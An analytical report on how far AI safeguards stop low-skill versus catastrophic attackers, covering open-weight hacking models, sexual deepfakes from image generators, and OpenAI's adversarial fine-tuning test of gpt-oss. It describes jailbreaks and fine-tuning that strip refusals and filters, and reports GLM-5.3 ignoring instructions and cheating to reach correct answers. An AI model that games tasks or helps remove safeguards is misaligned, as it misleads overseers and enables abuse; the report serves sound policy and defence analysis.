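Small harms from many attackers add up to a large total only if the harms are real and the model caused them. Saxe doubts that AI has added much so far. He notes that AI systems capable of writing convincing fraudulent messages have been available for a few years, and attackers have not completely changed how they operate. If a fraudster would have sent the message anyway, the model only saved him time.

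By saving low-skill attackers time, a model can help them harm more people. A fraudster who writes ten times as many messages may do more damage even if each message is no better. But a low-skill fraudster also needs victims who respond and ways to collect the money, which a model does not multiply as easily as messages.

Harm per success can also be large, because it depends on the victim as well as the attacker. *Supply chain attack lets ransomware group inside 40+ shipping companies* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a new ransomware group called n0n broke into a company that provides IT services to shipping, then used that access to reach more than 40 port authorities and maritime companies. Cimpanu did not link the attack to AI, and nothing suggests that n0n's members were beginners. But a beginner who got into the same supplier could have reached the same organizations. The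 average harm from the lowest tier of hackers may therefore come mostly from a few lucky successes, which makes it very hard to estimate from ordinary cases.

### Whether a modest safeguard is achievable

The objection is that the effort is futile. A column in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to focus on securing computer systems instead. Saxe agrees, partly because restricting models would require the United States and China to cooperate more closely than they have on other disputes.

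Britain's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, Z.ai's June 2026 model, trailed the best closed models at hacking by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. A safeguard that kept an ability from casual users for even a few more months would give companies time to fix their software. It would not have to last forever, but it would have to be on the model that attackers would choose.

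### GLM-5.3 without a floor

By the late summer of 2026, that model was probably GLM-5.3. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed it on 17 September and rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had given GLM-5.3's predecessor a "mixed" rating for safeguards and security.

Twelve days later Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The paper compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and restricted to trusted defenders because of its hacking ability. Both models tried to build working exploits, programs that use a software flaw to break into a system. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 56 times.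 The difference is small enough to be chance, so an open-weight model had matched a restricted one within about five months.

Z.ai's own figures are more uneven. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). At building exploits, it scored 54.4%, against 78.0% for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5, as eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported. The difference between finding flaws and building exploits matters for attacker tiers because a skilled person can turn a newly found flaw into an attack, and a defender can repair it, but a casual user can do nothing with it until someone else builds the exploit.

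Even a finished exploit is only part of an attack. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. In separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions, as Pogorelec (2026) also reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. An expert can notice when a model has taken a shortcut or gone outside its instructions, but a beginner may not.

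Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on the test. The same attacks never worked on Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. Outsiders cannot modify Claude's weights, so the attacks presumably required no tampering, and a casual user could have managed them. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Anthropic can also filter and monitor traffic on its own servers. Still, GLM-5.3 seems to have lacked even the weak barrier that refusal training can provide. Its release is therefore a poor test of whether modest safeguards work, though it is useful for studying what happens when a model lacks them.

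Running costs were not much of a barrier either. The base model has 700 billion parameters, according to eWeek. It would need about 840 gigabytes of memory, or six H200 processors, if each parameter took one byte and running the model took the extra fifth that Solaiman and colleagues allow. Six H200s would cost about $190,000 to buy, or $18 to $36 an hour to rent at the prices used earlier. Z.ai also sells access through its own servers. At Z.ai's prices, the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash built a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40, according to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu* (2026). The article adds that versions with the safeguards removed were already circulating.

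Z.ai might have had a better option than stronger refusals, which was to leave hacking practice out of the public version's training, much as other developers filter dangerous material out of pretraining data. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, describes the hacking ability as "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected. But Axios reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all its gains came from later training. Leaving out the practice would work if it produced much of the new ability, but not if the ability came mainly from general training in programming. Z.ai has not published a comparison that would settle which it was.

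### After the release

If weak refusals had been the main thing holding back unskilled hackers, attacks should have increased soon after the weights came out in late August. In early October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that there was "little public evidence that much has changed". He also suggested that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April, and that incidents would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends. He was answering people such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said that Mythos Preview in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster".

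Commentators called the run of bad news that followed "Black October". On 21 and 22 October, developers and researchers disclosed a series of serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had been in GitLab since 2014 (Le Fil IA, *Octobre noir*, 2026). Cimpanu reported that by 23 October attackers were exploiting one of these flaws, PHP2Shell. Lake (2026), in *'The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane'*, presented the month's incidents as evidence that AI had given attackers an advantage.

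Lambert (2026) partly revised his position on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by what he had written but was "nervous about it", and he no longer thought "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how companies maintain software. He also gave a reason why so much ability had produced so little visible damage, which was that finding an exploit is only one of several steps in an attack. The research group Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it with Firefox, but an attacker would still have to put the site online and get people to visit it.

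The incidents that researchers have traced to AI do not look like the work of beginners. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes criminals who used AI agents against an estimated 62 organisations. Affiliates carry out break-ins with ransomware that others have written, so they may not be experts, but these affiliates approved the agents' actions and already had a criminal business in which to use them. Le Fil IA reports that Microsoft attributed another campaign, against Microsoft 365 accounts at more than 2,250 organisations, to Storm-0940, a group aligned with China. The group used an openly available framework for AI-driven break-ins and in some cases gained privileged access in under three hours. A safeguard designed for casual users would probably not have stopped either campaign.

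Lambert points to an exponential rise in recorded vulnerabilities and to a *Wall Street Journal* report that the specialists who respond to break-ins were overstretched, but neither shows who is behind the attacks. A recorded vulnerability is only a flaw that someone, often a defender, has found. Defenders with access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

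That last point is part of Saxe's case that defenders stand to gain more than attackers. He argued in July, before GLM-5.3, that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can use AI to check software before releasing it. But even after a defender finds a flaw, an attacker who finds it independently can use it until the software's maintainers fix it and users install the update. Saxe's own list of what lets attackers in includes outdated software and accounts protected only by a password. These weaknesses are typical of organisations that neglect this kind of upkeep, which are the easiest targets for a beginner.

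None of this evidence distinguishes attackers by skill, so it cannot rule out a rise in low-skill attacks that was too small or too recent to stand out. But security researchers would probably have noticed a large wave in the first two months after the release, and none of these reports describes one. For hacking, this weakens the case for designing safeguards to stop low-skill attackers, because it suggests that they lack more than a compliant model. They also have to choose victims, get an exploit to them, stay hidden and collect the money. A safeguard prevents harm only when the attacker could do everything else. The case should therefore be stronger where an attacker needs little besides the model, as with sexual images of real people.

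## What image generators show about stopping low-skill misuse

Sexual images of real people are a good test of that idea. Open-weight image generators, which make pictures from written descriptions, have been publicly available since August 2022, and their best-known developer tried two different weak safeguards within four months. Earlier ways of faking a photograph either took practice or gave results few people would mistake for real. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) traces what happened once both obstacles were gone.

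OpenAI's DALL-E 2, released in April 2022, was the first generator to remove them. OpenAI kept the weights private, filtered sexual images out of the training data, screened prompts and results, and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers still got some sexual images out of it, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale against particular people. Four months later, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a comparable generator, with open weights.

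### The removable filter

Stable Diffusion came with a filter that compared each finished picture with 17 "sensitive concepts" and blacked out close matches. Stability AI did not publish the list. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out that it contained only sexual concepts, so the filter let violent images through. The filter also seems to have been an afterthought. Stability AI first announced a controlled release for researchers, then opened the model to everyone 12 days later. The developers added the filter only three days before the public release.

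Even a casual user could easily switch off Stable Diffusion's safety filter, as with any external filter on an open-weight model. Rando and colleagues argued that cleaning the training data would likely prevent more misuse than any filter on the output. The first versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images that contained pornography and, as a researcher later found, some images of child sexual abuse.

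Within weeks, free software could adapt the model to a particular person's appearance, which extended the danger from celebrities to anyone with photos online. Hobbyists also published versions of it specialised for sexual images, along with simple programs for running them.

### Version 2.0 and the return to version 1

In November 2022 Stability AI removed sexual pictures from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, as Rando and colleagues had recommended. The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, said the reason was child protection: "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model" (NSFW, "not safe for work", here means sexual). The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that users accused the company of censorship, and that one group planned to raise money for unrestricted models. Mostaque replied that users could fine-tune the sexual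 content back in. He evidently did not expect the filtering to withstand tampering, so he was trying to stop casual users.

The filtering also made the model worse for ordinary uses. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), it had dramatically cut the number of people in the training data, and users had to work harder to get decent pictures of people. Version 2.1 followed within weeks, with a less aggressive filter that still removed adult content. SDXL came out in July 2023, and its technical report gives no details about sexual training data. Kamachee and colleagues infer from how people used SDXL that the company had resumed training on sexual images.

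The comparison of the three generations is based on searches of Civitai, the model hub where most sexual derivatives circulate. The counts cover all sexual content, much of which doesn't depict real people, so they are only a proxy for abuse.

| Generation | Sexual training pictures | Search hits for sexual images | Derivative models tagged as sexual | Sexual derivatives per non-sexual one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
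| Stable Diffusion 1.x | Included | Over 179,000 | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Mostly removed | 128 | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | Not disclosed | Over 300,000 | 19,015 | 0.69 |

Kamachee and colleagues call the drop to 128 "a notable empirical success story", but the last two columns make it a less impressive result for filtering. Sexual derivatives fell by a factor of about 200 between the first generation and the second. The ratios imply that non-sexual derivatives also fell, from about 76,000 to about 930, a factor of 81. Most of the drop therefore came from people building far less on the model for any purpose. The lower share of sexual derivatives accounts for only the remaining factor of about 2.5.

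Some users did leave because of the filtering. One wrote on Reddit that version 2.0 was "abandoned because it can not generate any NSFW content". Others complained that the model was worse at generating people in general and no longer responded well to the names of celebrities and artists. Fortune (2022) reported Mostaque's explanation that the weaker response to names came from a new component for reading prompts, not from filtering. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that such factors may have contributed, and the Civitai counts don't show how much of the effect was due to each.

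*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) found that version 2.0 could still produce nudity despite the filtering. But it was worse at it than a model people already had on their computers, and that was enough to make them go back to the older model. At the end of 2024, people were still downloading Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face about three million times a month.

This supports the premise that small obstacles change what people do. It gives much less support to the idea that the change prevents harm, because users who wanted sexual images went back to version 1, just as users moved to substitutes when a single pirate site was blocked in Britain. Filtering version 1 before any substitute existed might have achieved far more, but nobody tested this.

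### Filtering out children instead

Mostaque had described two options, removing the sexual pictures or removing the children. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested the second. They trained generators on data from which they had filtered pictures of children, and used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses, for the image the model should be unable to make. Their security requirement against a given attacker is

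*t*₁ + *t*₂ · *Q* ≥ *t*max

Here *t*₁ is the time to adapt the model, *t*₂ is the time to make and check one picture, and *Q* is the number of attempts the attacker needs for a chosen chance of success. The developer picks *t*max, which could be 20 years. A company that hosts its model can aim for a very large *Q*. For an open-weight model, *t*₁ has to be close to *t*max, so that adapting the model takes about as much effort as training one from scratch.

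The filtered models fell far short of this. The best of more than 20 detection methods missed 6% of the children, which would leave millions of them in a collection of billions of pictures. After filtering, it took at most 12 prompts to produce the test image with high probability, although the children looked at least six years older than those from an unfiltered model. Fine-tuning, which takes less than an hour on cheap rented hardware, removed the protection, and the team showed that it could do so even if the filtering had been perfect. The filtering also made it harder to generate pictures of playgrounds or young women. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current methods of filtering out children give open-weight models no protection.

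That conclusion is compatible with the history of version 2.0. Creţu and colleagues measured what a determined person could do, while the Civitai counts show what people chose to do when an easier model was available. A filter that fails completely against someone willing to work on it for an hour can still deter people who won't spend five minutes.

### The models that came later

Developers seem to have made little use of this experience. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) still describes classifiers that screen prompts and generated images as the most common defences. Users of an open-weight model can remove these as easily as they could remove the 2022 filter.

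Open video generators are the newest case. Kamachee and colleagues read what the developers of ten popular model families had published and wrote to all ten. Only the developers of CogVideoX replied, saying they had done some unspecified filtering. Alibaba's report on its Wan models had one sentence on filtering sexual training data. None of the ten developers mentioned unlearning, protection against tampering, or testing how their models would behave after fine-tuning. Wan later accounted for 62% of the search hits for sexual video models on Civitai and an archive of its contents, compared with 41% of the hits for other video models. Alibaba's filter was either weak or easy to undo, but its report doesn't give enough detail to tell which.

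Better methods may exist. Kamachee and colleagues cite an unlearning technique that kept image generators from relearning sexual content for up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning. But Li, Wang and colleagues broke several defences of this kind just by varying the attack, so 2,500 steps is best treated as an upper estimate of how long the protection lasts.

### A few makers and many users

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives the fullest count of who makes derivative models. It draws on the public records of every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", from the site's launch in November 2022 to the end of 2024. Users had downloaded these 34,439 models, each usually made to imitate one real person, 14.9 million times. Uploaders used the tag loosely, and one target had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In a second sample, the team labelled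 15,349 derivatives from Civitai and Hugging Face by hand. About 2,080 of them imitated identifiable people, 96% of whom were women.

For ethical reasons the team did not run any of the models, so it judged their purpose from names, tags and descriptions. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models carried the tag "sexy" and 0.2% the tag "nude". Those shares probably understate the sexual use, because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to leave such tags out. However, download counts don't measure how many people used the models or how many images they made. One collector may account for hundreds of downloads, and some users will have wanted an innocent picture of a film star.

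These models came from 2,804 accounts. About half of the accounts uploaded one model each, and the other half, roughly 1,400 accounts, uploaded 96% of the total. One account uploaded 975 models. Downloads averaged about 5,300 per uploader.

The makers fit the description of hobbyist modifiers. According to guides, the work can take as little as 15 minutes on a good home computer. Tips can't have been much of a motive, since they came to about $1,500 for all 34,439 models. Some makers did work to order, though. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) describes Civitai's system of "bounties", through which users posted paid requests for particular content, so people who couldn't make a derivative themselves could hire someone to do it.

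The same arrangement exists among people who abuse children. The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity with legal permission to search for images of child sexual abuse and get them removed. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) describes a hidden forum that offered 202 ready-made models in December 2025, and one maker whom other users of one forum had thanked more than 3,000 times. Reputation seems to be the main reward there. The charity still sees a market for skilled makers, even though the tools keep getting easier to use.

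Many users go to a "nudifying" app or website, where someone else has already done the technical work, instead of running a model themselves. The research company Graphika, cited by Kamachee and colleagues, counted over 24 million unique visitors to 34 such services in September 2023. Many of the people who misuse these services are young. In South Korea's 2024 wave of sexual deepfakes, which reached more than 200 schools, universities and other institutions, over 80% of the people police arrested were teenagers. In a British survey cited by the Internet Watch Foundation, about one in eight 13- to 17-year-olds had seen people their age use AI to make sexual pictures or videos of others.

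The first premise of the floor-raising view, that most misusers have little skill, holds up well for images. But a teenager who uses an app never encounters the safeguards in the underlying model, because the app's operator has already removed them. A safeguard that only casual users cannot remove will therefore stop very few casual users. To protect against them, it has to stop the people who make the tools they use, so it should be designed for attackers at least one tier above the people who do most of the harm.

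Makers respond to how easy a model is to work with. Uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, an image generator that gave better pictures and was cheap to adapt. By that December, 44% of the Flux add-ons uploaded to Civitai imitated real people. If these qualities attract makers, a model that is harder to adapt should put some of them off. Makers would also have to repeat the extra work for each new victim, because a derivative that imitates one person can't be used to imitate another. But the need to repeat this work is disappearing. The Internet Watch Foundation reports that some newer models need only one picture of a person and no extra training.

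### What the abuse counts can show

The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity, keeps the most careful count of AI-made child abuse imagery. It confirmed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026). The total included 3,443 videos, up from 13 in 2024.

Together, these numbers imply that still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,030 to 4,586. This drop does not show that abuse declined, because offenders may have moved to video. Analysts also record an image as AI-generated only when the source or the file's metadata indicates it, so as the pictures get more realistic, more of them are probably counted as ordinary photographs. But The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives 491 reports containing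 such imagery in 2025, up from 193.

Victims' own reports better reflect misuse in schools. The Internet Watch Foundation helps run a service through which British children can ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken down, and since 2025 they have been able to say if they think an image is fake. The foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* gives 397 reports of suspected fakes in all of 2025 and 420 in the first half of 2026, so the rate has about doubled. Some of these images came from ordinary editing software, and some of the growth may only mean that more children have heard of the option.

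All of these counts cover only what somebody found or reported, so they miss whatever stays on private computers or encrypted networks. They also don't measure how many people made the images or how skilled those people were. The counts support the premise that many separate acts of misuse add up to serious harm, but they can't show how much of it a better safeguard in 2022 would have prevented.

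### Abuse without tampering

Models that companies run on their own servers also contribute to the problem. In late December 2025, users of xAI's chatbot Grok, which runs on the company's servers, began using its image-editing feature to sexualise photographs of real people in large numbers. They didn't have to remove a safeguard or download a model. Kamachee and colleagues cite a peak of 7,751 sexualised images an hour. The Internet Watch Foundation cites a Guardian report of about three million in 11 days, or about 11,400 an hour on average. That average is higher than the reported peak, so the two counts must have used different methods or definitions.

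OpenAI had shown with DALL-E 2 that a hosted generator need not produce sexual images, but xAI deliberately allowed sexual content in Grok. NBC News reported that Musk's social network X limited some of the images after a backlash, but that Grok would still make them.

Grok also seems to have attracted different people from the offenders on hidden forums. The Internet Watch Foundation found that those offenders mostly avoid hosted services, because a company could trace them, and that some forums ban members who try to use them. One user did share 16 images that he said came from Grok, three of which were illegal under British law, but the charity could not verify their source. Open-weight models remain these offenders' "tool of choice", and Casper and colleagues call modified open models the most common tools for making such material.

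Stronger safeguards on open-weight models would therefore most hinder committed offenders who want privacy. Casual users who act on impulse don't care where the model runs, so if open models became harder to misuse while one popular hosted service stayed lax, many of them would use that service instead.

### How far the lesson carries to text models

An image generator produces the harmful image itself, so the user can see at once whether the attempt worked and try again if it did not. With a text model, the lack of a laboratory or of a way to reach victims already stops many low-skill attackers, so a weak safeguard has fewer successful attacks left to prevent. Evidence that a weak safeguard would reduce image abuse therefore does not show that it would reduce attacks with text models by the same proportion.

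The largest text models also need more hardware than image generators, which run on a home computer. GLM-5.3, for example, needs several data-centre processors. Most casual users of these models will therefore rent access from a company that can add its own controls. Smaller text models run on home computers too, but they are less capable.

Old image generators also stay dangerous. A picture that was realistic enough to humiliate someone in 2022 still is, so one poorly safeguarded release can supply abusers for years. Once an unprotected generator is out, a six-month delay does almost nothing to prevent sexual image abuse, though the same delay may help a good deal in computer security.

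The failure of filtering in Creţu and colleagues' tests may not carry over to language models either, since filtering seems to work better on technical knowledge. An image generator trained on many pictures of people needs little further training to depict a child, whereas a language model trained on no virology would need a lot to learn the subject.

In one respect, text models are probably easier to misuse than image generators once someone has tampered with them. A maker of celebrity deepfakes has traditionally had to produce a new derivative model for each victim, but someone who removes a text model's refusals only has to do it once. After they upload the result, anyone can use it for almost any request the model is able to answer. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper counts about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people have explicitly fine-tuned to lack safeguards.

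## The argument that only attackers capable of catastrophe matter

Sexual images and petty fraud harm people one at a time. On the catastrophe-first view, a developer should leave such misuse to others and ask only whether a safeguard would stop someone who could kill thousands of people or cripple a country's hospitals. The argument has four premises:

1. The worst outcomes outweigh the sum of all the small ones.
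2. People who can cause them can also defeat a weak safeguard.
3. Police and online platforms can deal with ordinary misuse.
4. A safeguard that fails against serious attackers gives false assurance.

If all four are true, a safeguard that stops only casual users does nothing about the main danger and may make it worse.

### How likely the worst case has to be

Let *S* be the harm that ordinary misuse of a model causes in a year, *H* the harm from one catastrophe, and *p* the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would not have happened without the model. The catastrophe is the larger expected loss if

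*p* > *S*/*H*

If ordinary misuse cost $1 billion a year, a $10 billion cyberattack would outweigh it only if the yearly chance of one were above one in ten. For a $10 trillion pandemic, the threshold would be one in 10,000. The premise is much easier to defend for biological weapons than for hacking, where even a very bad attack is more likely to cost billions than trillions.

But nobody can measure *p*. Someone who puts it at one in 1,000 and someone who puts it at one in 100,000 will reach opposite conclusions about the pandemic, and with a large enough *H* the argument can justify forbidding almost anything. Özcan and colleagues warn against treating the absence of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety. It is some evidence, but only against very high values of *p*. Even if *p* were one in ten, there would be a 73% chance of three years in a row without a catastrophe. Better evidence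 has to come from the record of people who tried to cause mass deaths and what stopped them.

The premise is also not enough to support the conclusion, because a safeguard may be unable to reduce an expected loss even when that loss is very large, as in the hypothetical epidemic example.

### Which dangerous attackers a safeguard could stop

The claim that dangerous people can defeat weak safeguards is plausible for any organised group, because attacking the published safeguards costs at most a few hundred dollars in computing, which a group that can afford a laboratory can also afford. The claim is less obvious for individuals. Even a weak safeguard might once have stopped the microbiology graduate in Zhang's taxonomy, but he can now ask an AI agent to remove it or download a model that somebody else has modified.

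A government that can train its own large model loses little when a developer protects or withholds one, and its weapons scientists may know more than the model does. No safeguard can deny such a state programme the small benefit it would get from an open-weight model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, excluded these attackers when they tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. They assumed a skilled, well-funded attacker who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

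Defenders of the catastrophe-first view can answer that few states are so well equipped. A small country's weapons programme may employ good biologists but nobody who could build a leading AI model. Government hacking groups may also want to run far more operations than their staff can handle. Saxe thinks privately run agents could transform criminal and quasi-state hacking by helping with many tasks at once, even though most of these groups aren't held back by any single task.

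The attackers who matter are therefore those who could do mass harm with the model but not without it, and who could not build or buy a substitute. Most are skilled groups, and some are weaker states. This is a narrower and more sensible design target than everyone capable of catastrophe.

### Leaving ordinary misuse to the police

Victims of ordinary crimes complain, banks can trace the payments, and platforms can close the accounts involved. These crimes also recur, so police and companies can learn from the early cases, but nobody would want to rely on early cases to learn how to stop engineered epidemics.

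But open-weight models can leave the police with less evidence, since someone who runs a model at home creates no logs at a company. Police operations such as the one against booters help, but they are a poor substitute for prevention, because an arrest comes too late to protect a child whose classmates have already passed around a fake sexual image.

A defender of the premise could accept all this and claim only that policing prevents more ordinary harm per dollar than safeguards do. That may well be true of fraud, where banks already watch for suspicious payments, but it is harder to believe about sexual images.

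Outside defences also exist against catastrophes. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, recommend stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA and stronger cybersecurity for power grids and nuclear facilities. If developers don't have to stop fraudsters because such defences exist, their responsibility to stop terrorists is partly reduced too. A defence against fraud can still be worth having if it fails often, while even one failure against an epidemic may be unacceptable. But that difference depends entirely on the size of the harm, so the premise about policing adds little to the premise about worst outcomes.

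### When a weak safeguard makes things worse

A safeguard can mislead the developer who built it. Suppose the developer would release a model with probability *a* without the safeguard and *b* with it, and the safeguard prevents a share *r* of the harm from a given tier of attacker. Adding the safeguard increases the expected harm from that tier if

*b* · (1 − *r*) > *a*

If *a* is 50% and *b* is 80%, the safeguard has to prevent more than 37.5% of the harm to be worth having. If it prevents 60% of the harm from casual users and 5% of the harm from skilled groups, expected harm falls by 36% for casual users and rises by 52% for skilled groups. Someone worried about fraud would therefore be right to favor this safeguard, and someone worried about epidemics would be right to oppose it.

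The effect disappears if the safeguard does not change the developer's decision. Z.ai, for example, would probably have released GLM-5.3 even without its weak refusals. Then *a* equals *b*, and any protection is a gain. False assurance is a greater risk for careful developers, because they might otherwise hold a model back, and an impressive test result might persuade them to release it. The early results for TAR, which outside testers mostly failed to reproduce, could have persuaded a developer in this way.

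A developer can remedy this fairly easily. It can publish how capable an attacker the safeguard is designed to stop, then assume when deciding whether to release the model that the safeguard won't stop anyone more capable.

### Resisting attackers or withholding the model

The view that only attackers capable of catastrophe matter can lead to two different policies. A developer could try to build a safeguard that resists every well-resourced attacker, or it could withhold any model that such an attacker could use to cause mass harm, regardless of the model's safeguards.

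Nobody can currently make an open-weight model resist attackers capable of catastrophe. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget (at least $1 million). That is at least 5,000 times the cost of the $200 attack on a filtered model, and at least 50 times the $20,000 that the same attack might cost on a model with 700 billion parameters. A developer who accepts the catastrophe-first view therefore has to withhold the weights of any sufficiently dangerous model.

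Fasano and colleagues explain that Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview because it expected the same hacking ability to spread to many other models. The five months before GLM-5.3 caught up were useful because people can repair software. Five months would help much less against an engineered virus, since developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer than fixing a program.

Withholding a model also keeps it from people who would use it well, and Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. They propose stages between full release and none, with stricter conditions for more capable models. In their later article, they suggest that some weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 was a very brief version of this.

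A developer who is willing to withhold a model needs a rule for when to do it. Let *A* be the model's dangerous ability after the best modification an attacker could afford, and *B* the best such ability among open-weight models already available. An absolute rule allows release only if

*A* < *T*

where *T* is a fixed level of danger. A marginal rule allows it only if

*A* − *B* < *ε*

where *ε* is a small permitted increase. The marginal rule takes account of substitutes, but *B* can go up with each release. Twenty releases that each add two points to a test score would raise the best score by 40 points without anyone breaking the rule.

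### The attackers in published policies

AI companies' safety policies mostly set absolute thresholds, defined by who would gain from the model. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, which Wallace and colleagues quote, a model counted as "High" in biology if it gave novices meaningful extra help towards creating known biological threats. Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy had one threshold for significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, and a higher one for substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework referred to actors with low to medium resources. Meta's distinguished people of low or moderate skill, who might make known weapons of medium impact, from highly skilled people who might make worse ones. Companies revise these documents often, so the 2025 wording is a guide to how they think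 about attackers but may not match their current rules.

A threshold for novices fits the catastrophe-first view at least as well as the floor-raising view, because the harm in question is mass death. The threshold specifies who would use the dangerous ability but not who would remove the safeguard, and with an open-weight model those can be different people. OpenAI's gpt-oss test gave the person modifying the model an expert's resources, then compared the result with a threshold for novices. This makes sense if the expert shares the modified model or belongs to the same group as the novice.

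For hacking, by contrast, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI expected most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to carry out many more operations. A safeguard against that danger would have to stop experts, which is much harder than keeping an expert's knowledge from a novice.

Governments have been less specific. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with its AI Act, includes among weapons risks both making attacks possible for more people and making attacks more damaging. Özcan and colleagues note that, because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, the code encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release and on warning downstream users. They found that the United States had only voluntary guidance in July 2025, with no enforceable rules specifically for open-weight models.

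China moved towards export controls in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) describes draft rules that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that help find software flaws. The draft cites the danger to critical infrastructure and defence industries, which suggests its drafters were thinking of serious attackers.

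Even a precise threshold has little effect if a company does not apply it. Özcan and colleagues observe that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own framework.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests, and later published an assessment of the model. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests. In that assessment, Wallace and colleagues assumed that attackers would remove the refusals, and tried to find out how dangerous the model could then become.

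The team assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and the seven-figure computing budget. That attacker falls near the top of this report's skilled-group tier. The test was probably somewhat harsher than an attack by such a group would be, because the team used OpenAI's own best training methods, which few outsiders could match.

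The team first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and its score on a difficult general science test held up. They then trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in hacking.

In biology the model improved a good deal, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It did well on written questions but fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after extra training aimed at that weakness. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge it beat o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below the High threshold, by one point. It did worse than o3 on the other in-house biology tests. In tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, the modified gpt-oss averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points more than a DeepSeek model with web access.

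The hacking results were weaker. The team trained the model on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose, but the gain could have been due to chance, and the score stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, where an attack took a sequence of steps, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. Most failures came from general problems, such as wasting time or giving up on a promising approach, which training on hacking did not fix.

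Repeated attempts might have made up for some of this. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to reach a 75% success rate on the professional puzzles. They thought a well-funded attacker could afford that many when searching publicly available code for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system. For hacking, these results are now mostly of historical interest, because GLM-5.3 could complete some simulated multi-stage attacks only a year later.

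In deciding whether to release gpt-oss, OpenAI considered both how dangerous the models could become and how much they added to what other open-weight models could already do, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the maliciously trained versions did not reach High capability in biology or hacking. OpenAI also found that on most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. It released the gpt-oss weights and kept the maliciously trained versions private.

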